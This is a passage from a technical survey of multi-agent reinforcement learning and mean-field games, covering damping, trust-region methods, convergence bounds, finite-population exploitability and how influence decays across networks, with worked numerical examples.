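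With a fixed temperature, the experiments reached the exact equilibrium in this game and in a rock–paper–scissors game. In the epidemic game, a fixed temperature that converged for the uniform prior did not keep improving the result, and the process had not converged after 1,000 iterations. Raising the temperature by a constant factor each time the prior changed kept the policy closer to a prior that was already good, which reduced exploitability to about 0.068, roughly a quarter of the lowest exploitability reached with a uniform prior.

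Prior descent adds an outer loop around a loop that already takes a lot of computation. Cui and Koeppl did not try it with neural networks, but they expected it to improve the results in the taxi game. For games with a constant population, Yardim and colleagues leave open whether periodically updating a reference policy can remove the bias, although a similar scheme had found the exact equilibrium in two-player games with hidden information.

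## Does it help if each agent changes its policy slowly?

A bonus for randomness stops agents from overshooting, but it also moves the equilibrium. Damping leaves the equilibrium alone. In each round, the population moves only a fraction α of the way to its new response, for example because only that fraction of the agents reconsider. In the crowding game, if a share x of the agents is on the left and f(x) is the softmax response to it, the next share is

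(1 − α)x + αf(x)

Any x with f(x) = x stays where it is for every α, so damping neither adds nor removes equilibria.

At τ = 0.25, the slope of f lies between −2 and 0, and full responses overshoot. The slope of the damped map lies between 1 − 3α and 1 − α. If α is below 2/3, this slope stays strictly between −1 and 1, so the damped loop is a contraction. In the table, 90 per cent of agents start on the left.

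| Round | α = 1 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.211 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0.770 | 0.515 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.237 | 0.492 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.761 | 0.504 |
| Long run | 0.02 and 0.98 in turn | 0.24 and 0.76 in turn | 0.5 |

The best Lipschitz constant is ½, at α = ½, where the distance from the even split at least halves in every round.

Damping lets the loop converge at lower temperatures. In the version of the game that doubles the penalty on the right, the undamped loop stops converging below about τ = 0.73. The damped loop still reaches the more accurate equilibrium at τ = 0.1, from any start, if α is below 0.23. At low temperatures, the largest permitted α is roughly proportional to τ, so the loop needs more rounds as τ falls.

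With exact best responses, no fixed α stops the cycle, but a small α shrinks it. At α = 0.1 in the original game, the share on the left eventually alternates between 47 and 53 per cent instead of 0 and 100, and exploitability falls from 1 to 0.03. Fictitious play amounts to damping with an α that shrinks as 1/n in round n, so its averages approach the even split.

### Trust regions for one learner

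Learners that improve their policies from experience have their own reason to take small steps, even when no other agent is present. Suppose a learner has collected data under its policy π and is considering a new policy π̃. Let A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) be the advantage of an action, the amount by which it beats the old policy's average. The new policy's value J(π̃) is then exactly

J(π̃) = J(π) + Σ w̃(s) π̃(a | s) A(s, a)

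where the sum runs over states and actions and w̃(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s under the new policy. The learner doesn't know w̃, because it has not tried the new policy. The surrogate objective L(π̃) replaces w̃ with the visits w under the old policy, which the data do reveal.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, rests on a bound for the resulting error. If the policy changes by a total variation distance of at most δ in every state, and no advantage is larger than ξ in size, then

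J(π̃) ≥ L(π̃) − 4ξγδ²/(1−γ)²

The error is quadratic in δ because it is a product of two quantities of order δ. One is the change in how often states are visited. The other is the advantage averaged over the new policy's actions, which is of order δ because the average under the old policy is zero. By Pinsker's inequality, δ² is at most half the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state, so the error can be replaced by a KL penalty with coefficient 2ξγ/(1−γ)².

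The gain in L is linear in δ and the penalty is quadratic, so a small enough step is certain to help. Take γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, and suppose that a deterministic policy gives zero probability to an action with an advantage of 0.5 in every state. Shifting probability δ to that action raises L by 5δ, against a penalty of 360δ², so the bound guarantees an improvement for any δ below about 0.014. Steps this small make learning slow, so in practice TRPO drops the penalty and maximises L within a fixed limit on the policy change, called the trust region.

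### Several learners at once

The bound assumes that the learner's decision process stays the same. If the other agents also update, their change δ can move the learner's value by up to Rδ/(1−γ)², where R is the range of the rewards. This maximum shift and the learner's gain are both linear in step size, so shrinking every agent's steps does not make the shift negligible relative to the gain.

Whether slow policy changes help depends on how well the agents' interests align. Suppose two agents share a reward of 1 if exactly one of them picks up a parcel, and 0 otherwise. If each picks it up with probability 0.4, the expected reward is 0.48. Either agent could raise this to 0.6 by always picking up the parcel, but if both do so, the reward drops to 0. If both instead raise their probability only to 0.41, the reward rises to 0.4838, just short of the 0.484 it would reach if their separate gains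 added exactly. With a shared reward, a change that helps one agent also helps the other, so only the interaction between their changes can hurt, and that interaction shrinks quadratically with step size. In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so no step size can guarantee that both improve.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, look for a guarantee for teams whose members update simultaneously, each from its own local view of the state. They limit the changes of all the policies together. Let N be the number of agents and let δ now be the sum of their average total variation changes. They prove that an agent's return rises by at least

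(1/(1−γ)) · [U − 2Nγξδ/(1−γ)]

where U is the sum of the surrogate gains from all the agents' updates. They conclude that improvement follows if δ is small enough.

Under this formula, smaller steps do not guarantee improvement. Each agent's surrogate gain is at most 2ξ times its own policy change, so U is at most 2ξδ. The penalty also shrinks in proportion to δ, so the bracket can be positive only if Nγ/(1−γ) is below 1, that is, if γ < 1/(N+1). For five agents and γ = 0.9, the penalty is at least 45 times the gain at any step size. The proof treats every other agent's update as a disturbance of the transitions, which adds an error linear in δ. The single-agent bound was useful because its error was quadratic.

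When agents share one reward and all see the full state, the team is a single learner with a joint policy, so the TRPO bound applies to it. If each of N agents changes its policy by δ, the joint policy changes by at most Nδ, and the penalty in the bound grows as N²δ². The terms in which several agents' changes interact are of the same order. If every agent's update contributes a similar gain, the total gain grows only as Nδ. The largest safe step for each agent is therefore proportional to 1/N.

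### Clipping and the number of agents

Most practical algorithms limit their steps by clipping. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, and its objective gives the learner no further gain for moving this ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε. Two team versions, IPPO and MAPPO, clip each agent's ratio separately. IPPO's value estimates use only local information, while MAPPO's can use the whole state.

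Sun and colleagues show that if an agent's ratios stay between 1/(1+ε) and 1+ε, its policy changes by a total variation distance of at most ε. The exact limit is ε/(2+ε), or about ε/2 when ε is small. The sum of these bounds grows with the number of agents, so Sun and colleagues advise smaller clipping ranges for larger teams.

The experiments used the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of video game battles in which each agent controls one unit. Clipping did not strictly bound the ratios. In a battle with five agents, they exceeded 1.2 at ε = 0.1 and reached 1.6 at ε = 0.3, and they kept growing as the learner made more passes over the same data. Still, in the first policy update, the average total variation change stayed below 0.2 for every agent at ε = 0.1, while without clipping the values spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. The sum of these changes over all agents grew nearly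 in proportion to team size.

On four maps, ε = 0.1 gave steadily improving returns and beat all the larger ranges. At 0.5 and 1.0 learning soon stalled, especially with 10 or 27 agents. For those two team sizes, Sun and colleagues recommend values such as 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. At 0.01 the range was too small, and teams of five and eight agents hardly improved. IPPO and MAPPO performed about equally well, which suggests that limiting the steps mattered more than giving the value estimates extra information about the other agents.

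These results fit the 1/N argument but are a weak test of it. A single PPO learner also does badly with a wide clipping range, so part of the damage at 0.5 and 1.0 may not come from the other agents. Comparing two ways of clipping is more informative. Clipping the ratio of the joint policy, which the TRPO bound supports directly, gave better results than clipping each agent's ratio, even with 27 agents, and the gap widened as ε grew. Sun and colleagues suspect that dividing the trust region evenly among the agents is wasteful, but leave open how best to divide it.

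### Updating in turn

Agents can avoid the interaction between their changes by updating one after another. In the parcel game, the first agent raises its probability from 0.4 to 1, and the reward rises to 0.6. The second agent then responds to a partner that always picks up the parcel, so it lowers its own probability to 0, and the reward rises to 1. When both agents updated at the same time, the reward ended at 0.

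Kuba and colleagues (2022) built this into an algorithm called HATRPO. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the algorithm splits the team's joint advantage into a sum of the agents' individual advantages. In the two-agent case,

A(s, a₁, a₂) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂)

where A₁ is the advantage of the first agent's action, averaged over the second agent's old policy, and A₂ is the further advantage of the second agent's action once the first agent's is known. If each agent in turn makes its own term positive on average, the sum is positive. This gives a guarantee that the team's return never falls from one round to the next. It depends on the shared reward, and each agent must know the new policies of those that updated before it.

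Another approach keeps the updates simultaneous and divides the trust region unevenly among the agents. Li and colleagues (2021) split the joint limit into a separate limit for each agent and train an additional model to approximate the KL divergence. Their method needs a value function over the team's joint actions, which becomes computationally demanding as the team grows.

### A KL bound on the effect on others

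Instead of limiting policy changes, an algorithm can measure them and steer towards changes that disturb the other agents less. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems*, do this with a language model that writes demonstrations for agents such as vehicles in a city. They divide the agents into groups and bound how much a change in one group's policies can affect the total return of everybody else:

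√2/(1−γ)² · max|r| · Σ KL_k

Here r is the total reward per step of the agents outside the group, and KL_k is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies of group member k. The paper calls the first quantity reward volatility and the sum policy divergence.

The printed bound is false for small changes because it is missing a square root. The proof replaces total variation by KL/√2, but Pinsker's inequality gives √(KL/2). For example, suppose γ = 0 and a learner receives 1 whenever another agent plays a certain action. If that agent's probability of playing it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the learner's value rises by 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.0201, so the printed bound is only 0.028. With the square root around the sum, the bound is 0.20. The corrected bound is the familiar Rδ/(1−γ)², with R = 2 max|r| and the joint policy change δ expressed through KL.

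The missing square root matters less in the algorithm than it would in a proof of convergence. For a demonstrated action, the divergence is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the agent's current policy gives the action. When p is below about 0.37, the divergence exceeds 1, and the printed formula is valid but looser than the corrected one. The algorithm also uses the other agents' rewards and the policy divergence only as feedback. One group at a time follows the demonstrations while the other agents keep their policies. The language model then revises the instructions that coincided with the worst rewards for the others or the greatest policy divergence. Taking a square root would not change which instructions have the greatest divergence.

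### Trust regions and damping in mean-field games

*Finite-Sample Convergence Bounds for Trust Region Policy Optimization in Mean-Field Games* (Ocello, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2025) combines small policy steps with damped population updates. It studies games with finitely many states and actions and an entropy bonus with temperature τ. An inner loop improves the policy while the population stays fixed. At step ℓ, the new policy is a geometric average of the old policy, with weight (ℓ+1)/(ℓ+2), and the softmax policy for the current Q-values, with weight 1/(ℓ+2). An outer loop then moves the population a fraction α of the way towards the distribution that the new policy produces after M time steps.

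Their convergence condition is one-sided. Write F(μ) for the distribution after M steps when agents respond optimally to μ. Ocello and colleagues assume that, for some C below 1 and any two populations,

(μ − μ′) · (F(μ) − F(μ′)) ≤ C‖μ − μ′‖₂²

where the dot is the ordinary inner product. The condition limits only the part of the response that points in the same direction as the original change. If the response points the opposite way, the left side is negative, and the condition holds however strong the response is.

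To see how this makes damping work, let D be the Euclidean distance from μ to the equilibrium μ*, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of F in the same distance. Since F(μ*) = μ*, expanding the square of the damped step gives

(new distance)² ≤ [(1−α)² + 2α(1−α)C + α²L²] · D²

The bracket is below 1 when

α < 2(1−C)/(1 − 2C + L²)

This has the same form as the step-size limit for gradient learners under diagonal strict concavity, so a larger L requires a smaller α but never prevents convergence.

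For the crowding response at τ = 0.25, C = 0 and L = 2, so the limit is 0.4. The true limit is 2/3, because the response opposes the change rather than just failing to reinforce it. Ocello and colleagues use stricter limits to obtain simple rates. With these constants, their limits on α would be 0.2 for exact best responses and 0.056 when the inner loop only approximates them. At α = 0.056, their formula gives about 190 rounds to bring the initial term in the squared distance below 0.01. In the game itself, four rounds at α = ½ are enough.

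When the algorithm must learn from samples, the number of interactions it needs to reach an exploitability of ε in the game with the bonus grows as 1/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore requires about 64 times as much data. With the mirror ascent of Yardim and colleagues, halving the error requires only about four times as much, but their result relies on stronger assumptions and measures error as a distance between policies. Ocello and colleagues also assume that the learner can restart from a fixed distribution of states and simulate transitions for any population it chooses.

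The algorithm was tested on a 5 × 5 grid with three walls. All agents start in one corner, prefer uncrowded cells and receive extra reward near the opposite corner. Exploitability settled after a few iterations at temperatures of both 0.05 and 0.3, and the agents ended up spread around the target. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment because it assumes that the reward is Lipschitz in the population, and the crowding reward is proportional to −log μ(s), whose slope grows without limit as a cell empties.

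### A partner that changes slowly

So far every agent has followed the same cautious rule, but a learner may face a partner it can't control. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car's autopilot and a human driver who is still getting used to it.

The two agents share one reward, between 0 and 1 per step, and play T episodes. The learner knows the rules of the environment, but it must commit to a policy before each episode and sees the partner's policy only afterwards. Radanovic and colleagues assume nothing about how the partner chooses its policies except that they change slowly. Between consecutive episodes, the partner's policy in any state may change by an ℓ1 distance of at most a constant times T^(−k), for some k > 0. They also assume that, under any pair of fixed policies, one step shrinks the distance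 between any two state distributions by at least a fixed factor.

They measure success by regret, the total amount by which the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, would have outperformed the learner. Their algorithms keep it to the order of

T^max(1 − 3k/7, 1/4)

If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes T, the average regret per episode goes to zero. The orders of magnitude below are for 10,000 episodes and ignore constants.

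| k | Partner's largest change per episode | Regret | Regret per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 3,700 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1,400 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 190 | 0.019 |
| 1.75 | 0.0000001 | 10 | 0.001 |

Slowing the partner beyond k = 1.75 brings no further improvement. At k = 0.5, the partner's policy can still change a lot. Changes of 0.01 per episode add up to 100 over 10,000 episodes, enough to cross the whole range of policies, which is 2 wide, fifty times. For a given speed, k also depends on the length of the run. A partner that changes by 0.01 in every episode has k = 0.5 over 10,000 episodes but only k = 0.25 over 100 million, so any fixed speed counts as fast if the run is long enough.

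The learner handles policy changes by forgetting old data. In each state it runs an algorithm that favours actions with high Q-values in past episodes and counts the latest episode twice. The simpler version restarts after each segment of a fixed number of episodes. Shorter segments keep old data from misleading the learner but give it less time to learn. The policy can change abruptly at each restart, and Radanovic and colleagues point out that a human partner may react badly to this. Their second algorithm averages over segments of many lengths, which makes the policy change gradually and keeps the regret of the same order.

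If k = 0, the limit on how much the partner may change does not shrink as the run gets longer. Radanovic and colleagues prove that keeping regret below the order of T is then computationally hard, provided that the standard problem of learning parity with noise is hard. That problem is to find which hidden subset of bits determines a label when some of the labels are wrong. The learner sees every past policy of its partner, so the obstacle is computing time rather than missing information. It could keep a running score for each policy on a fine grid and favour those that have done well, but the number of policies to score grows exponentially with the number of states.

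Low regret alone doesn't mean that the pair does well together. The comparison is with the best fixed policy against the partner's actual behaviour, which may be poor. Radanovic and colleagues therefore add a smoothness condition. Let OPT be the highest long-run average reward the pair could achieve. If the learner plays its part of an optimal pair of policies, its average reward against any partner policy must be at least λ · OPT − m · v, where v is what any other policy of the learner would earn against the same partner. Averaging this over the episodes and using the definition of regret gives

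average reward ≥ (λ · OPT − regret/T)/(1 + m)

for long episodes. With λ = m = 1, the pair is guaranteed half the optimum once the regret per episode is negligible. A partner that stubbornly plays badly can make a high λ impossible, and then no speed limit on its changes helps.

### Fast values and a slow population

In a mean-field game, a single learning rule can have a fast and a slow component. *Convergence of Multiscale Reinforcement Q-Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Game and Control* (Angiuli, Fouque and colleagues, 2024) studies one representative agent that keeps a table of Q-values and an estimate of the population. After each step, the agent adjusts the Q-value of the action it took and shifts its population estimate slightly towards the state it has reached. The two learning rates shrink at different speeds. If they fall as n^(−0.6) for the Q-values and n^(−0.9) for the population,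 for example, the Q-value learning rate is about 16 times larger after 10,000 updates.

When the values update faster than the population, they almost converge for the current population before it changes much. The population then drifts towards the distribution produced by agents responding to the current one, and the limit is a mean-field equilibrium with softmax policies. When the values update more slowly, the population has time to respond to a policy before the values change, and the limit is the common policy a planner would choose as best for the whole population.

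A variant of the crowding game shows how the equilibrium can differ from the planner's solution. Suppose the penalty on the left is the share x of agents there, and the penalty on the right is always 1. In equilibrium everyone goes left and gets a penalty of 1, since the left is never worse than the right. A planner would send half of the agents each way, for an average penalty of 0.75. The planner's version of Angiuli and colleagues' theorem does not cover this variant because it assumes a deterministic optimal policy. In the planner's problem, the algorithm also has to keep a separate population estimate for each state-action pair.

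For the equilibrium case, the proof approximates the slow component by a differential equation. In the crowding game it would read

dx/dt = f(x) − x

which is damping with infinitely small steps. Its slope at the even split is −(1 + 1/(2τ)), which is negative at every temperature, so the population returns to the even split even where full responses cycle.

In the general theorem, Angiuli and colleagues assume that the slow component settles rather than proving it. They require the differential equation to have a single equilibrium that attracts every starting population. They give a sufficient condition for this, based on a contraction, but note that its use is limited because it holds only at high enough temperatures. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other in one step, and that K_μ be smaller than the number of states times the smallest transition probability.

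The final error depends on the action gap g, the difference between the Q-values of the best and next-best actions. With |A| actions, the limiting population is within

2|A|^(3/2) · e^(−g/τ) / (|S|p_min − K_μ)

of the population that follows the best actions, in ℓ1 distance, where |S| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest transition probability. For two actions, a gap of 0.5 and a denominator of 0.1, the bound is 0.38 at τ = 0.1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.05. It is no help in games whose equilibrium requires unequal mixing. With the doubled penalty on the right, the two Q-values draw together as the temperature falls, e^(−g/τ) approaches ½ instead of 0, and the bound never becomes small.

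### What Lipschitz constants leave out

Aydın and Başar prove that separating the timescales gains nothing if Lipschitz constants are all one knows. Suppose v is the error in the values and m the error in the population, and one update of each satisfies

new v ≤ a·v + b·m

new m ≤ c·v + d·m

with non-negative constants and both a and d below 1. Updating the two together converges if bc < (1−a)(1−d). If the values settle first, their error falls to at most bm/(1−a), and one population update then multiplies m by at most d + bc/(1−a). This is below 1 under exactly the same inequality. With a = 0.9, b = 0.2, c = 0.1 and d = 0.5, both schemes converge, and with c = 0.3 the bounds guarantee neither. Aydın and Başar prove the equivalence for any number of components and any order of fast and slow updates, including several populations of which some adapt faster than others.

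Agents need not solve their whole decision problem in every round, because updating the values once per population update converges under the same condition, though the speed can differ. In the example with c = 0.1, the simultaneous scheme shrinks errors by about 5 per cent per update, while letting the values settle shrinks the population error by 30 per cent per round.

Such a test also does not capture the benefit of damping. If a response has Lipschitz constant L, the damped response has a constant of at most (1 − α) + αL, and this bound is below 1 only if L is. Yet the crowding game has L = 2 at τ = 0.25 and converges with damping. As with gradient learners, convergence depends on the direction of the response, which a Lipschitz constant does not measure.

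Three games with the same constant illustrate this. In the crowding game, agents leave the left when the share there rises. In the herding version, where agents like company, more of them join. In a chase, one group wants to be on the same side as a second group, which wants to avoid it. At τ = 0.25, an even split is an equilibrium in all three games, and near it the response to a small change is twice as large as the change.

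| Game | Factor per damped step near the even split | Returns to the even split if |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | 1 − 3α | α < 2/3 |
| Chase | √((1−α)² + 4α²) | α < 0.4 |
| Herding | 1 + α | never |

All three games have the constant 2, so a theorem that used only this constant could not guarantee that small steps restore the even split, because in the herding game they don't. The one-sided condition of Ocello and colleagues requires C to be below 1. Near the even split, C is −2 for crowding, 0 for the chase and 2 for herding, so the condition excludes only herding. With L = 2, the general limit on α is exactly 2/3 for crowding and 0.4 for the chase.

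With damping, the herding agents do settle, but at a different point. From any uneven start, the population moves towards having 98 per cent of agents on whichever side began with the majority, and a smaller α only slows this down.

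## Does each agent's influence shrink with the number or distance of agents?

If a hundred opponents each change their policy by a total variation distance of 0.01, their joint policy can change by 0.63. At γ = 0.9, the tight bound on one learner's loss is then 9.5 out of a possible 10. The lever game attains this bound because any single opponent can end all future rewards. Few large systems give every participant that much power. In traffic, one car among thousands hardly affects the flow, and a queue on the far side of a city takes time to reach a driver.

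### One agent among N

If rewards and transitions depend only on the population shares, one agent moving to another state changes those shares by 2/N in ℓ1 distance. Every other agent's rewards then change by at most 2L_μ/N, and its next-state distributions by at most 2K_μ/N. If all N agents move together, these bounds rise to 2L_μ and 2K_μ. Averaging therefore stops the others' total influence from growing with their number, but does not make it small.

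The 1/N weight matters when N real agents play a mean-field equilibrium, which assumes an infinite crowd. In a finite group, an agent's own choice shifts the shares slightly. In the crowding game with the doubled penalty on the right, everybody goes left with probability 2/3 at equilibrium. If an agent counts towards the crowd on its own side, it can gain 1/(3N) by always going left, which is about 0.003 with 100 agents.

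Chance usually matters more than any one agent's influence. When N agents each flip a coin to choose between two sides, the share m on the left differs from ½ by about 0.4/√N on average. Suppose that agents can also accept a free bet that pays |m − ½|. In the mean-field game, m is exactly ½, so the bet pays nothing and declining it is optimal. In a group of 100, accepting it earns about 0.04 on average, so a mean-field equilibrium in which everybody declines has an exploitability of about 0.04 there.

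### How the error builds up

Yardim, Goldman and He bound this exploitability for games with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Each step adds new sampling noise of at most |S|√(π/(2N)) to the population, and the population update multiplies the existing deviation by at most L_pop. After h steps, the expected ℓ1 distance between the actual population and the mean-field one is therefore at most

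|S|√(π/(2N)) · (1 + L_pop + … + L_pop^h)

The deviation affects an agent's rewards directly. It also changes the agent's transitions, so errors in the agent's own state distribution accumulate over time. Writing L for L_pop, the total exploitability is at most of order

- H²/((1−L)√N) if L < 1
- H³/√N if L = 1
- H²L^H/((L−1)√N) if L > 1.

The table applies their explicit constants to a game with two states, L_μ = 0.2, L_s = 0.3, K_s = 0.6 and K_a = 0.4. K_μ is 0.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Each entry is the number of agents that guarantees no agent can gain more than 5 per cent of the maximum total reward.

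| Steps | L_pop = 0.7 | L_pop = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 1.4 million |
| 20 | 111,000 | 72 million |
| 40 | 445,000 | 48 billion |

The sharper noise bound √(|S|/N) would divide these numbers by about three but would not change how they grow. If K_μ is 0, the bound grows only as H²/√N.

### When large numbers hardly help

Yardim, Goldman and He also prove that the exponential growth is unavoidable in general. Their proof adds rewards to their six-state system, in which a small majority on the left or right grows until every agent is on one side. In each two-step round, agents choose action A or B. The reward for A is the size of the agent's own side divided by the size of the larger side, and the reward for B is the size of the opposite side divided by the size of the larger side. Small extra terms make the equilibrium unique.

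In the mean-field game, the population stays evenly split, both actions give a reward of 1, and the equilibrium policy picks each with probability ½. In a finite group, the random imbalance at the start grows about eightfold per round, though the proof needs only fivefold growth. Once all agents are on the same side, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. An agent that follows the equilibrium policy then receives ½ per round on average, while one that always plays A receives 1.

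With a million agents, a typical initial imbalance is 0.05 percentage points, and all agents are on one side after four rounds. With a billion agents, this takes five rounds. In a 20-step game, always playing A gains about 3 points out of a possible 10 with a million agents and about 2.5 with a billion.

The theorem states that the exploitability is at least of order H unless N is at least of order 2^H. Apart from the small extra terms, the loss that the proof guarantees is

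H/4 − 24 − (5/9) log₅ N

For a million agents, this is positive from 116 steps on, but if N is as large as 2^H, only after about 2,200 steps. The constants therefore greatly overestimate how many steps it takes for the problem to start, as the example with four rounds shows.

Yardim, Goldman and He observe that the finite game has a simple approximate equilibrium in which every agent follows the same fixed policy, with an average exploitability per step of order (log N)/H. The mean-field solution does not capture this equilibrium because an infinite population never becomes concentrated on one side.

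### Stationary games

For discounted games with a constant population, Yardim, Goldman and He assume that the update never increases the ℓ1 distance between two populations. The exploitability is then at most of order

1/((1−γ)³√N)

The population's deviation from equilibrium can grow in proportion to time, the resulting errors in the agent's own state distribution add up, and so do the rewards. Each of these three effects contributes a factor of 1/(1−γ). If L_pop is below 1, the deviation stops growing and one factor disappears.

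Without that assumption, the exploitability can be at least of order N^(log₂ γ) for any γ above 0.71. The counterexample is similar to the finite-horizon one, except that the majority switches sides every round. In the proof, the imbalance doubles per round, so it takes about log₂ N steps to grow from 1/√N to full size. A loss that starts then is discounted by γ^(log₂ N) = N^(log₂ γ).

| γ | Rate | Factor for a million agents | Increase in N that halves the error |
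|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | N^(−0.32) | 0.012 | 9 times |
| 0.9 | N^(−0.15) | 0.12 | 96 times |
| 0.99 | N^(−0.0145) | 0.82 | 6 × 10²⁰ times |

At the usual rate of 1/√N, a million agents would reduce the error by a factor of 1,000, and halving the error would take four times as many agents. However, the game in the proof depends on N, with a reward term that shrinks exponentially as N grows. The proof therefore shows that no better rate holds for all games, but it doesn't establish the rate for a fixed game as its population grows.

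### Sampling a few agents from many

If a group of agents matters only through the share of agents in each state, a random sample of k agents estimates those shares with an error of order 1/√k, however large the group is. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) applies this to a team with one global agent, such as a warehouse controller, and n local agents. The team's reward is a term for the global agent plus the average of the local agents' rewards.

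The algorithm first learns Q-values for a smaller team with only k local agents. When it runs, the global agent randomly samples k local agents at every step and acts as if they were the whole team. Each local agent does the same with k − 1 others. If a local agent has four possible state-action pairs, the part of the Q-table that describes the local agents as a group has about n⁴ entries for the full team and k⁴ for the smaller one. For n = 1,000 and k = 20, the full team needs about a trillion entries and the smaller one about 160,000.

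Anand and colleagues prove that the error in the Q-values is Lipschitz in the total variation distance between the sample of k agents and the full team of n. The expected distance is at most ½√(|Z|/k), where |Z| is the number of local state-action pairs. This bound is 0.1 when |Z| = 4 and k = 100. The resulting policy's value is within order 1/√k of the optimum, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiments, policies improved steadily as k approached n. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making* (2024) applies the same sampling to only the global agent's decisions.

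A small sample of agents still requires plenty of data. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) bounds the error in the Q-values learned for k agents by

1/√k + γr/(1−γ)² · √(2 ln(2B/p)/m)

where r is the largest local reward, B the size of the Q-table, p the probability that the bound fails, and m the number of samples per update. The first term is the error that remains when the algorithm stops after a finite number of updates. Suppose that the global agent has two states and two actions, local agents have two states, γ = 0.9, r = 1, k = 100 and p = 0.01. The first term is then 0.1, and the second falls to the same level at about 27 million samples per update. The team size n does not appear in the bound.

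These results depend on a favourable structure. A local agent's next state depends only on its own state and action and on the global agent's state, so K_μ = 0. This rules out the tipping that made large populations unpredictable in the six-state game. The agents also share one reward, so no agent gains by exploiting the others' sampling errors.

### Agents that are not quite alike

The mean-field argument can accommodate some differences between agents' policies. Each step adds at most (K_a/2)Δ to the population's deviation, where Δ is the average ℓ1 distance between the agents' policies and the common one. With K_a = 0.4 and L_pop = 0.7, a single agent with an arbitrary policy changes the long-run population by at most 1.33/N. If 1 per cent of the agents behave arbitrarily, Δ is at most 0.02 and the population changes by at most 0.013.

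Small differences shared by all agents do not average out. Suppose each agent's transition probabilities differ from the model's by up to ε in ℓ1 distance. If the differences all point the same way, the long-run population can move by ε/(1 − L_pop), whatever N is. For ε = 0.01 and L_pop = 0.7, this is 0.033. With the value constant of 2.37 from the earlier example, that movement changes a learner's optimal value by at most 0.08, in addition to the effect of its own transition differences. Adding agents therefore cannot reduce the error to zero in an approximately symmetric game. If L_pop is above 1, a small common bias can grow over time, as an initial imbalance does.

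Anand and colleagues handle larger differences between agents by making an agent's type, such as car or lorry, a fixed part of its state. The game becomes symmetric again, but the extra states increase the sampling noise. Agents never change type, so the update preserves any difference between two populations' mixes of types, and L_pop can't be below 1. A contraction argument must therefore compare only populations with the same mix.

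### Influence that fades with distance

In many systems, agents interact only with their neighbours. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, give the examples of wireless users who share an access point, people who can infect each other, and connected roads. In their model, each agent's next state depends on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Its reward depends on its own state and action, and its policy depends on its own state.

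Qu, Wierman and Li define exponential decay as follows. For every κ, changing the current states and actions of all agents more than κ links away changes agent i's Q-value by at most

cρ^(κ+1)

for some constants c and ρ < 1. They prove that this always holds with ρ = γ and c = r̄/(1−γ), if rewards lie between 0 and r̄. An effect travels at most one link per step, so the change cannot reach agent i before step κ + 1. From then on, each reward changes by at most r̄, and the discounted sum of these changes is r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1−γ).

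This bound is exact when agents sit on a line and each one copies its left neighbour's state and earns 1 per step in state 1. If all agents more than κ links to the left switch from state 0 to state 1, agent i is in state 1 from step κ + 1 on. The decay comes entirely from discounting and is slow. At γ = 0.9, the bound falls below 0.1 only for agents more than 43 links away, and at γ = 0.99, only for agents more than 687 links away.

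*Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves the same result for policies that can also depend on neighbours' states, and *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still uses these constants. The proof requires agents to act on local information. If all agents react to a public signal that depends on every state, such as a market price, a distant change can affect all of them at once. Distance can also be measured between states instead of agents, as in *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which combines network structure with population distributions.

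### Weak links

Influence fades faster if each link passes on only part of a change. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, measure the strength of a link by C_ij, the largest total variation change in agent i's next-state distribution when only agent j's state changes. For j = i, both the agent's state and its action may change. If the C_ij add up to at most ρ < 1 over all j, for every agent i, exponential decay holds with

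- rate ρ and c = r̄/(1−ρ) for long-run average rewards
- rate γρ and c = r̄/(1−γρ) for discounted rewards.

The printed theorem also allows negative rewards down to −r̄, for which c must be twice as large.

For the proof, let d_j bound the change in agent j's distribution, and let d be the vector of these bounds. Each step replaces d with Cd. At the start, d_j is 0 for agents within κ links of i and 1 for all others. Multiplying by C spreads influence by at most one link, so d_i stays 0 for the first κ steps. Each row of C sums to at most ρ, so d_i is at most ρᵗ at any later step t.

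Consider a long line of agents with states and actions 0 and 1. Agent i moves to state 1 with probability

0.1 + 0.2sᵢ + 0.2aᵢ + 0.2s_left + 0.2s_right

and earns 1 per step in state 1. Every agent plays action 1 exactly when it is in state 1. C_ii is 0.4 and each neighbour adds 0.2, so ρ = 0.8. At γ = 0.9, the decay rate is 0.72. The table shows how much agent i's Q-value can change if all agents more than κ links away switch from 0 to 1.

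| κ | Discounting alone | With the interaction condition | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 2.57 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1.33 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.10 | 0.00001 |

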